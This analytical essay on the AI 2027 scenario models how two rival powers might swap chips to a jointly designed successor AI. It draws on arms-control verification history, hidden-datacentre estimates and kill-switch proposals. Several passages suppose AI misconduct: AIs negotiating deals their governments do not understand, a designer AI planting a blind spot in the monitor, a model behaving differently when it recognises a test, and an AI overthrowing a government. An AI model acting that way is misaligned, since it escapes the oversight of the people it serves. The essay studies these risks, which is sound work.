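In theory, two AIs can hand everything to a joint successor without either risking going first, but replacing the chips of two countries takes months. During that time, each side runs partly on the successor and partly on its old AI. In Appendix P, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a side that breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. It would have to fight both that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure and all of its adversary's.

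### The balance of power at each stage

The example can be turned into a simple model. Suppose fighting strength is proportional to computing power, one side has A of it and the other has B, and each has replaced a fraction f of its chips. If the first side defects, it keeps only its old chips, so the fight is

A(1 − f) against Af + B.

If the two sides start with 1 unit each, a side that defects at f = 0.3 has 0.7 against 1.3 and should expect to lose. But in December 2027 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. If the two countries keep that ratio, America would have 3.5 against China's 2.5 at the same stage, and could still expect to win if it defected. It loses its majority only when f passes (1 − B/A)/2, which is 0.4 here.

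| Stronger side's advantage | Its position if it defects at 30% | Replacement needed to end its majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.7 against 1.3 | Any |
| 2 to 1 | 1.4 against 1.6 | 25% |
| 3 to 1 | 2.1 against 1.9 | 33% |
| 5 to 1 | 3.5 against 2.5 | 40% |
| 10 to 1 | 7 against 4 | 45% |

The early months of the swap therefore protect equals better than they protect the weaker side. China is still better off than without a deal, since America's advantage falls from 5:1 at the start to 1.4:1 at 30 per cent. But America can see its advantage disappearing, which gives it a reason to attack early, as in Fearon's commitment problem.

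The strength of that reason depends on what the treaty gives America. Suppose a side's chance of winning equals the share of all computing power that is on its side. America's chance is then 83 per cent before the swap and 58 per cent at f = 0.3. If the treaty gives America 83 per cent of the resources at stake, it never gains by fighting, even on the first day. If the treaty splits the resources equally, America can expect to gain by fighting until f reaches 0.4. In the July bargain Safer-4 gets most of the resources of space, so the terms probably provide some of the deterrence that the half-finished swap can't.

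### Soldiers, missiles and first strikes

Computing power is a poor measure of military power today. A government keeps control of its soldiers and older missiles whatever its datacentres are running. If only a share k of the stronger side's strength depends on AI chips, it keeps its majority until f passes (1 − B/A)/(2k). With a 5 to 1 advantage, that threshold is 80 per cent of the chips if k is one half, compared with 40 per cent if k is 1. If k is below 0.4, America would keep its majority even after replacing every chip. Treating computing power as military power becomes more reasonable later in the story, when AIs run the robot factories and most new weapons.

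Nuclear weapons help the weaker side because they let it deter an attack without having a majority. It needs only enough surviving warheads to make victory not worth having, as long as the other side's superintelligence hasn't found a way to stop them.

A defector could also disable the converted machines before they do anything, since it knows where they are and controls their electricity. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, relatively cheap attacks could disable today's top AI datacentres for months, and a government could attack buildings on its own soil more easily than a foreign saboteur could. If the first strike disables a share s of the converted machines, the stronger side keeps its majority until f passes (1 − B/A)/(2 − s). At 5 to 1, that threshold is 53 per cent if the strike disables half of them and 80 per cent if it disables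 them all.

This may explain why *AI 2027* calls for a supermajority. Without a first strike, replacing half the chips would be enough against a rival of any strength.

Two countries with equal computing power are less safe than they look if the strike also disables machines in the other country. Suppose a defector at f = 0.3 disables all of its own converted machines and half of its rival's computing power. The defector then has 0.7 to its rival's 0.5. Before the swap began, it would have had 1 to 0.5, so the swap reduces the temptation to defect but doesn't remove it.

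### Which chips to replace first

The formula doesn't include the rival's progress, because a side that replaces its chips restrains only itself. Suppose one of two equal sides has replaced 30 per cent of its chips and the other none. The side that has waited could start an even fight, 1 against 1, while the side that has replaced chips would have 0.7 against 1.3 if it started one. Each side would therefore like the other to go first, which is why the two countries in the slowdown ending upgrade in step. Small batches also help, because a side that stops after its rival's latest batch is ahead by only that batch.

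Unequal sides have a better option, though Kokotajlo and colleagues don't use it. America could replace 40 per cent of its chips before China replaced any. America would still have 3 units running its own AI against China's 1, so it would be safe even if the converted machines did nothing to help it. China would get through the most dangerous part of the swap before giving up any of its own chips.

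Replacing the most important chips first, as the scenario suggests, would also shorten the dangerous period. If a fifth of a country's chips do half of its militarily useful work, such as running weapons factories and command networks, replacing that fifth would account for as much of that work as replacing half of all the chips at random. The "significant minority" of October 2028 might then be enough to deter even the stronger side.

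However, each side knows much better than its rival which of its own chips are most important. A side that wanted to cheat would offer the less important ones, such as those that process tax returns. The rival could ask for a full inventory and choose for itself, but if the inventory were accurate, the rival could also use it to target the other side's most important chips.

### Whether the successor would fight its host

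The model counts every converted chip as fighting strength for the treaty, but chips can't fight on their own. Consensus-1 would need control of drones, robots, factories or communications that kept working after the government cut the power to its datacentres.

If Consensus-1 could only stop working, its chips would count for neither side, as they would after a completely successful first strike. Equal sides would still be protected once 30 per cent of chips had been replaced, because a defector would have 0.7 against the other side's 1. But a side with a 5 to 1 advantage would keep its majority until it had replaced 80 per cent of its chips. The weaker side's protection therefore depends heavily on whether Consensus-1 can do more than stop working.

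Giving the machine that ability means that each government arms something designed to disobey it. Governments in *AI 2027* might agree to this because they rely on AIs for advice and don't understand what those AIs have negotiated. A government that did understand would probably object that a machine strong enough to enforce a treaty against it could also overthrow it, as happens to China's government in the story in 2030.

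Consensus-1 would also have to decide when the treaty had been broken. A late batch of chips could be the start of a defection or the result of a flood at the factory. If Consensus-1 waits for proof, a cheater gains time, and a superintelligence can do a lot in a few days. If it acts on suspicion, a delivery problem could start a civil war, and a rival that wanted a war could fake the evidence.

### How large a datacentre a country could hide

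Either side could also break the treaty secretly, and Appendix P concedes that both can easily hide datacentres running forbidden AIs. It proposes that once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, that infrastructure must "hunt down and expose" the hidden sites.

Consensus-1 would be much better at finding a hidden datacentre than any foreign inspector, because it could examine the electricity grid, customs records and payrolls from the inside, continuously and in both countries. But the AI that hid the datacentre also helped to design Consensus-1, so it would know how Consensus-1 searches and might have built in a blind spot.

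The most obvious clue is power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI datacentres, puts Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 megawatts, with computing power equal to 1.112 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 850 watts per H100-equivalent, before counting the cooling equipment:

| Hidden computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electricity needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 8.5 megawatts |
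| 100,000 | 85 megawatts |
| 500,000 | 425 megawatts |
| 1.5 million | 1,280 megawatts |

Almost all of this electricity becomes heat, and the equipment needed to remove it is hard to disguise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several, because companies' own publications are not enough. A site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

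These figures assume an ordinary building on the surface. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a harder case that the *AI 2040* team worked through. The Chinese Communist Party uses smuggled chips to build a secret AI project underneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which at today's efficiency would need 425 megawatts, or about 2 per cent of the Three Gorges Dam's capacity. More efficient chips would need less. An underground site beside the turbines needs no long power line that a satellite could photograph.

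Chip records are the other main clue. *AI 2040* proposes using them to trace chips outside giant datacentres, and estimates that about 1.5 per cent of existing chips could escape the whole search. Inspectors can be fooled, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* relays an allegation that shell companies in Southeast Asia built whole datacentres to specification, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took them apart and shipped the servers to China in suitcases. Nvidia disputes this, but chips can be moved after an inspection, so one successful visit proves little about where they will be a month later.

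The swap would make this problem worse, because it takes millions of working AI chips out of monitored buildings. If a country removed 10 million H100-equivalents and 1 per cent went missing, that would be enough to fill a hidden datacentre of 100,000. Inspectors would have to watch the old chips being destroyed as closely as they watched the new ones being installed.

A secret datacentre normally needs builders and technicians, any of whom could reveal it. In the world of *AI 2027*, robots could do much of that work, so fewer people would know about it.

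### What a small hidden share could achieve

After a complete swap between equals, a side that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its computing power would have 0.015 units against 1.985, or about 1 to 130. It couldn't win an open war at those odds, but it might use the time to develop something better.

By the rule of thumb in Appendix S, a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the computing power previously available does research about 5 per cent as fast, so one year's progress would take it 20 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that hidden sites are tolerable in the short run. In the long run, if everyone else has stopped, the advantage goes to whichever side is better at smuggling and spying. Hidden sites can't compete if the monitored datacentres keep advancing.

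*AI 2040* has the most detailed estimates of what such a project could do. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving America unambiguous evidence, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and America carried out its side of the plan competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

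One of the modellers gave further estimates in a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Even with a competent smuggling programme, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would have around a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI that outperforms top human experts at everything before 2040 without being found. The chance that the deal dissolves or seriously decays by then is about 50 per cent, so the modellers think the treaty is more likely to fail openly than through secret cheating.

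The team acknowledges that this is uncertain. Its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and they believe more work could improve the analysis considerably. Much depends on how likely inspectors are to find a site each year. A project with a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year would have an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten years. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, its chance of surviving that long would be 35 per cent.

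According to the scenario, cheating would not be worthwhile because its chance of success is low. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain even from a project that never won, because the treaty would meanwhile slow America down. Even without that benefit, cheating with a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the gain from winning is more than nine times the loss from failing. Control of the future could easily be worth more than nine times the harm of a diplomatic scandal, so the penalty for getting caught has to be severe.

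Better algorithms would make a hidden cluster more dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, then in about six years a project with 1.5 per cent of today's computing power could do what all of it can do now. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander estimates that a hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He also warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, deals that don't rely on trust become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

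*AI 2040* tries to delay this by holding back algorithmic progress and letting the monitored datacentres grow, since a secret project can copy an idea but not a datacentre. Keeping algorithms secret wouldn't solve the problem either. In a debate about the plan on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

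Kokotajlo argues that people who fear small secret projects should be even more alarmed by a world without a deal, because if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big datacentres could do it in a few months. This is a good argument for signing a treaty before superintelligence exists. It is less reassuring in *AI 2027*, where both sides already have superintelligences when they begin the swap.

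To cheat during the swap, a country only has to keep a copy of its old AI, without inventing anything new. If it had been running a million copies, it could run 15,000 on 1.5 per cent of its chips, and they might attack the successor's software or design a weapon that needs no large army. The country could also switch everything off and wait. A trillion one-byte weights fit on a single storage drive, which gives off no heat and needs no staff, so a search for datacentres would miss it. Consensus-1 can realistically deny the country only a large supply of chips to run the copy on, so permanent control of the chip factories matters more than the search.

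### Kill switches and datacentres abroad

*AI 2040* deters defection without asking an AI to fight its own government. Each country gets the means to destroy the other's new computing power, which the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo explains two ways to arrange it and recommends using both:

- New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips need codes from America.
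- America builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country can seize the other's, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived.

The code-controlled chips resemble the licensed chips that Petrie proposed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) traces a similar "operating license" to a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank found that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Locating datacentres abroad is the cruder method, meant for governments that distrust the codes.

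The purpose is to make progress reversible. Computing power keeps growing under the deal, so a race that would take a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. Destroying what the countries built after the deal would return both to roughly where they started. Kokotajlo wants this to be damaging enough that no country would do it over a tariff dispute, but less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on Virginia.

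Tom Davidson doubts that it would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he uses the team's own estimates that computing power will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who took several days to detect it would be too late. The defector might also have secretly disabled the kill switches and sent troops to defend its datacentres.

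Davidson worries most that neither side would punish cheating by destroying the other's datacentres. If America defects, China can destroy America's new datacentres only by accepting the loss of its own. The expectation of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would protect the side that cheats. China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, since America could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

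China would also come out of the exchange weaker. In the scenario, America has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the stored chips were all that survived, America's advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to about 10:1.

Kokotajlo largely accepts the point about willingness. He imagines a new American president who pushes ahead towards superintelligence with a plausible safety argument, while other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies. America then calls their bluff. He still prefers this to today's situation, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

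Third countries would complicate matters further. Friedman objects that the plan assumes Canada and Mongolia are available, though host governments have their own interests and leverage. Kokotajlo would find other hosts if these refused, and he expects several countries to want the influence that comes with hosting a superpower's datacentres. That is plausible, but a host could use that influence to seize or destroy the chips for its own reasons. Davidson adds the problem of a third AI power such as Europe. If some of Europe's datacentres were within China's reach and others within America's, America would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

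He and Kokotajlo both take seriously an alternative in which countries ban new datacentres and let AI improve slowly through better software. That leaves less computing power for a defector to seize. It also makes hidden datacentres more dangerous, because the better software leaks to them and monitored computing power no longer outgrows theirs.

Leaders might not order a strike, so Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the datacentres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible, since no politician could withdraw it out of fear or hope. But each government would have to be sure that the system would strike if the other side cheated and not otherwise, so both would again have to check the aims of a machine that neither could overrule.

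## What arms-control verification has and has not achieved

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two AIs design Consensus-1 under the motto "trust, but verify". Ronald Reagan often quoted this Russian proverb to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, including when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Arms control provides the longest record of what inspection can do between rivals who expect each other to cheat. Inspectors have watched governments destroy thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical warfare agents, but governments have also hidden whole weapons programmes from their treaty partners for years.

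### Missiles at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the American share at 846 and the Soviet share at 1,846. Inspectors made five kinds of visit:

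- They counted the missiles at each declared site and compared the count with the owner's list.
- They watched the owner destroy them.
- They confirmed that each closed base had stopped handling them.
- They came back at short notice to look for any that had returned.
- They lived beside one missile factory in each country and checked what came out.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates of a plant at Votkinsk in Russia from July 1988 under the INF Treaty, and up to 30 more lived outside one at Magna, Utah. This is the nearest precedent for inspectors watching chip factories, and it worked. But missiles are much easier to inspect than chips. They are metres long, and because the treaty banned them completely, a single one in the wrong place was a violation.

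The treaty also did not require the owners to destroy the most valuable part of each weapon, the warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they could reuse the warheads on other systems. A country that surrendered its old AI chips but kept a copy of its old AI would be in a similar position.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of having a banned cruise missile, and it repeated the charge every year until 2018. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. Six years later Russia dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy missiles of the banned type. American intelligence had detected the violation, but five years of complaints from the United States did not get Russia to remove the missile.

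### Counting warheads under a cover

New START, in force from February 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers (missiles and bombers), and could own up to 800 launchers in all. The limit on spare launchers was meant to prevent a sudden expansion.

A satellite can count missile silos but can't see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose. The treaty therefore relied on declarations, with inspections to test them:

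1. Twice a year the two sides exchanged figures for their weapons and where they were. Between exchanges they reported changes, using 43 types of notification listed by the U.S. State Department.
2. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were of weapons not deployed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
3. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked a missile, and the host opened its nose and draped the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors counted the shapes.
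4. If the host said that one of the shapes wasn't a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

The two countries made 294 inspections and sent 17,516 notifications in about eight years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspections covered only a small sample. If one missile in 20 carried an extra warhead, ten random picks would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a country with 500 missiles would be taking that risk every year to gain 25 extra warheads, which would make almost no difference to a force of 1,550.

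Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then stopped sending its own. Without inspectors in Russia, American officials relied on satellites and other remote intelligence. They judged that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

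The limits roughly held for nearly six years without inspections, the last three of them also without data exchanges. The most likely reason is that both countries had planned their new weapons around the limits and had little to gain quickly from breaking them. This record is encouraging for treaties in general, but less so for a treaty on superintelligence, where a few months of cheating might be decisive.

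In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States didn't respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two countries without binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that no negotiations have begun.

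Both countries could reverse the treaty's effects fairly quickly, because many of the warheads it kept off missiles and bombers are in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and hundreds more onto submarines over many months. If both countries loaded everything they could, which the federation considers highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

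### Poisons and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons worldwide and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors monitored the plants that destroyed them. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin, at a plant in Kentucky.

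The inspectors could confirm that a government had destroyed the weapons it declared much more easily than they could confirm that it had declared them all. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported that he had kept back several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites it hadn't been told about.

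The convention's remedy for this is the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory and which the host has no right to refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that did so and found nothing would look foolish, and it might have to open its own secret sites in return.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The scale of the programme became clear only after 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the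 institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection published by the research organisation RAND, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls this a blatant violation. He adds that norms against biological weapons seem to have at least slowed their spread to minor states and non-state groups. A ban without inspections may therefore restrain those who are only mildly tempted, but neither superintelligence in *AI 2027* fits that description.

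Routine inspections exposed none of these violations. A defector revealed the Soviet programme, a new government revealed the Libyan shells, and American intelligence found the Russian missile. Inspections probably deterred cheating at the sites they covered, and so pushed it elsewhere. Detecting it there usually required someone who was willing to talk.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspection

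Inspection works well at declared sites, yet rivals seldom agree to more of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a puzzle much like Fearon's about war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and two rivals who cut back equally would be as safe as before and richer. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

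Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspectors see more than violations. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. They model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, the first state will keep the deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds before the other side can react, and k is the cost of that effort. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. S is the most the deal can offer the cheat over having no deal. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

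Suppose λ is 10 per cent, k is 1 and S is 10. If the new weapons would be worth 50, the right side is 4, and monitoring has to catch at least one effort in three. If they would be worth 80, it has to catch two in three, so more decisive weapons require more intrusive inspection.

The second condition limits how much monitoring a state can allow, because monitoring also improves the other side's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, the other side would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If that point comes when monitoring catches half of all attempts to cheat, the two states can agree to limit the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 80.

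Coe and Vaynman show that when a deal fails, the cause is the danger of being inspected. Without that danger, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state that catches its rival immediately is no worse off than if it had never signed.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. They wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons, but the same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

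Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They set no limits on aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen.

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can verify compliance while limiting what inspectors see. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. In the second round, it asked for access to only one production facility, at Votkinsk. The plant still assembled missiles that the treaty allowed, so American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but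 both sides accepted that risk.

Coe and Vaynman chose a few cases for their variety, so they can't say how often the trade-off is the main obstacle. But they estimate that the arms races they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has at least been expensive.

They also suggest a solution that fits Consensus-1 fairly well, in which a third party could inspect everything and report only whether each side was complying. In practice, each side has to believe that the monitor is impartial and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it, as the Americans reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq. A joint successor would be such a monitor, so the two AIs would only have to determine whether they can trust what they have built.

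### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

The hardest version of this problem in nuclear arms control is still unsolved in practice. A treaty that cut the number of warheads, and not just missiles, would need inspectors to confirm that an object due to be dismantled was a real warhead, since a country could otherwise dismantle fakes. But the owner can't let inspectors look inside, because the design is among its most closely guarded secrets.

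One answer is an information barrier. A sealed instrument measures the radiation from a closed container, compares it with agreed values, such as the ratio between two forms of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. Deciding who builds the instrument is difficult, because the owner would fear that the inspectors' version secretly recorded the full measurement, and the inspectors would fear that the owner's version had a hidden switch that turned the light green.

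The two sides usually design the measuring instrument together so that both can trust it. Britain and Norway began doing this in 2007 to test whether a country with nuclear weapons and one without could agree on a device. The two sides can make several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The inspectors have to choose before any measurement, because the warhead's owner will never let an instrument leave after it has measured a warhead.

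In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1970s processor found in early home computers. The chip's makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later, and its circuits are large enough to inspect. Two superintelligences could use the same approach for their simplest monitoring equipment, but not for a chip that has to run Consensus-1.

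Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed an instrument that never records the secret at all. It compares a suspect object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that the inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile:

1. The owner works out in private how many neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead and reach each detector. Suppose the number for one detector is 2,000.
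2. The owner loads that detector in advance with the difference between this number and an agreed total. If the total is 5,000, it loads about 3,000 counts. It does the same for every detector and prepares two identical sets.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the suspect object.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both.
5. If the two objects match, every detector reads about 5,000, whatever the design.

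A fake that let 2,500 neutrons through would give a reading of 5,500. Counts of this size normally vary by about 71 (the square root of 5,000), so an excess of 500 would be unmistakable. The owner also loads the detectors by a random process, so an honest owner's readings scatter as any count of 5,000 would and reveal nothing secret.

To pass off a fake, the owner would have to load one set of detectors to suit the fake and hope that the inspectors put that set in the right place, which they would do half the time. If the inspectors repeated the test ten times with fresh detectors, the owner's chance of succeeding would be about one in 1,000.

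In 2016 a Princeton team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the idea on arrangements of small metal cubes, and the detectors revealed when they differed. Two years later a group at MIT tested a related method, which identifies materials by the gamma rays they absorb, on stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads. No treaty uses either method yet.

### What Beijing would have given away

At the June 2028 summit in the slowdown ending, the Americans ask for DeepCent-2's weights and Beijing refuses. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that Beijing would be right to refuse even if DeepCent-2 were loyal, because anyone holding the weights could run copies of China's best AI, search for inputs that make it fail, and rehearse a war against it. The Americans therefore could not infer from the refusal whether DeepCent-2 was honest, just as Iraq's obstruction did not prove that it had weapons.

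The second American offer, which let the Chinese run the tests themselves, had the opposite fault. It exposed almost nothing but also proved almost nothing. The diplomats never looked for a compromise between the two offers, like the sensor at Votkinsk.

One compromise would be an information barrier for weights. The two governments could jointly build an isolated facility, put DeepCent-2 and the American inspection tools inside it, and release only the verdict. Cankaya's design for checking AI workloads includes such a facility.

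The facility could protect the weights, but inspectors would still need something to measure. Plutonium gives off radiation that its owner can't switch off, but nobody knows of a comparable sign of loyalty in a neural network. DeepCent-2 could also behave differently if it recognised the test. The zero-knowledge method doesn't help either, because it shows that two objects are the same, and the negotiators had no AI that both sides accepted as honest to compare with DeepCent-2.

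Comparison is more useful later, when both countries are installing Consensus-1. By then they have an agreed reference and need to know only that every machine runs the same thing. They can check this with a hash, without neutron measurements. The warhead work therefore supports what was already the easiest part of the device.

### How these scholars apply the record to AI

Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman, who also worked with Coe on the trade-off, are pessimistic about ordinary treaties on AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the chances of limiting a technology with both civilian and military uses depend on whether an outsider can tell those uses apart, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspections have to be intrusive, and if the technology is also widespread, those inspections expose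 much of the economy and the armed forces.

In their chapter of the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments let them in. Inspectors of a leading AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of its use, and could learn about much of the economy and the army at once. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

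One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring it to carry watermarks or run on separate hardware. That might work for the AI of 2025, but it would do little in *AI 2027*, where the same superintelligence designs the weapons and runs the economy.

Brundage is more hopeful in his chapter, because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could try to account for most of each country's computing power, until the unexplained remainder is acceptably small. He thinks this is possible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. He also notes that past treaties took years of research and negotiation.

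The disagreement is about whether a useful inspection has to reveal algorithms and data. Vaynman and Volpe assume that it does. The INF negotiators faced a similar assumption about missile factories, but found a sensor that allowed useful inspections without revealing secrets. Systems that report only whether a state has complied could do the same for AI, so the "dead zone" may reflect the limits of 2025 inspection tools more than the nature of AI. But no two hostile states have tried such a system.

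In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe also list conditions for an agreement to survive the temptation to cheat: any secret lead must be short, its advantage must be limited, and the first country to reach artificial general intelligence must not be able to eliminate its rivals. *AI 2027* assumes the opposite in each case. By their reasoning, an ordinary treaty would fail in that world, which is the best argument in the collection for something as drastic as a joint successor.

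In his chapter, Fearon questions whether the advantage would be so large. He argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. It would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, and admits he has no answer to that.

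If he is right, G in Coe and Vaynman's condition is much smaller than *AI 2027* supposes, and two nuclear powers could rely on fairly modest inspections. His case is convincing for the AI of the next few years, but less convincing for millions of copies of a superintelligence working for years, which might find a method he hasn't considered. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe. If Beijing thinks an American AI is about to neutralise its missiles, it may attack whether or not that is true.

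### After a violation, and after a withdrawal

In his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked how countries should respond once they detect an arms-control violation. There is still no good answer. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can find a violation, but the other parties have to decide what to do about it. They can complain, impose sanctions, build the same weapon or leave the treaty. The United States complained about Russian violations of the INF Treaty for five years and then withdrew. Syria lost its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after it used chemical weapons.

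The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is partly right, but restraint can also be sensible. If Russia did exceed its New START limit by a few warheads in 2024, a response would have achieved little. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and rivals can reach agreements even in tense times.

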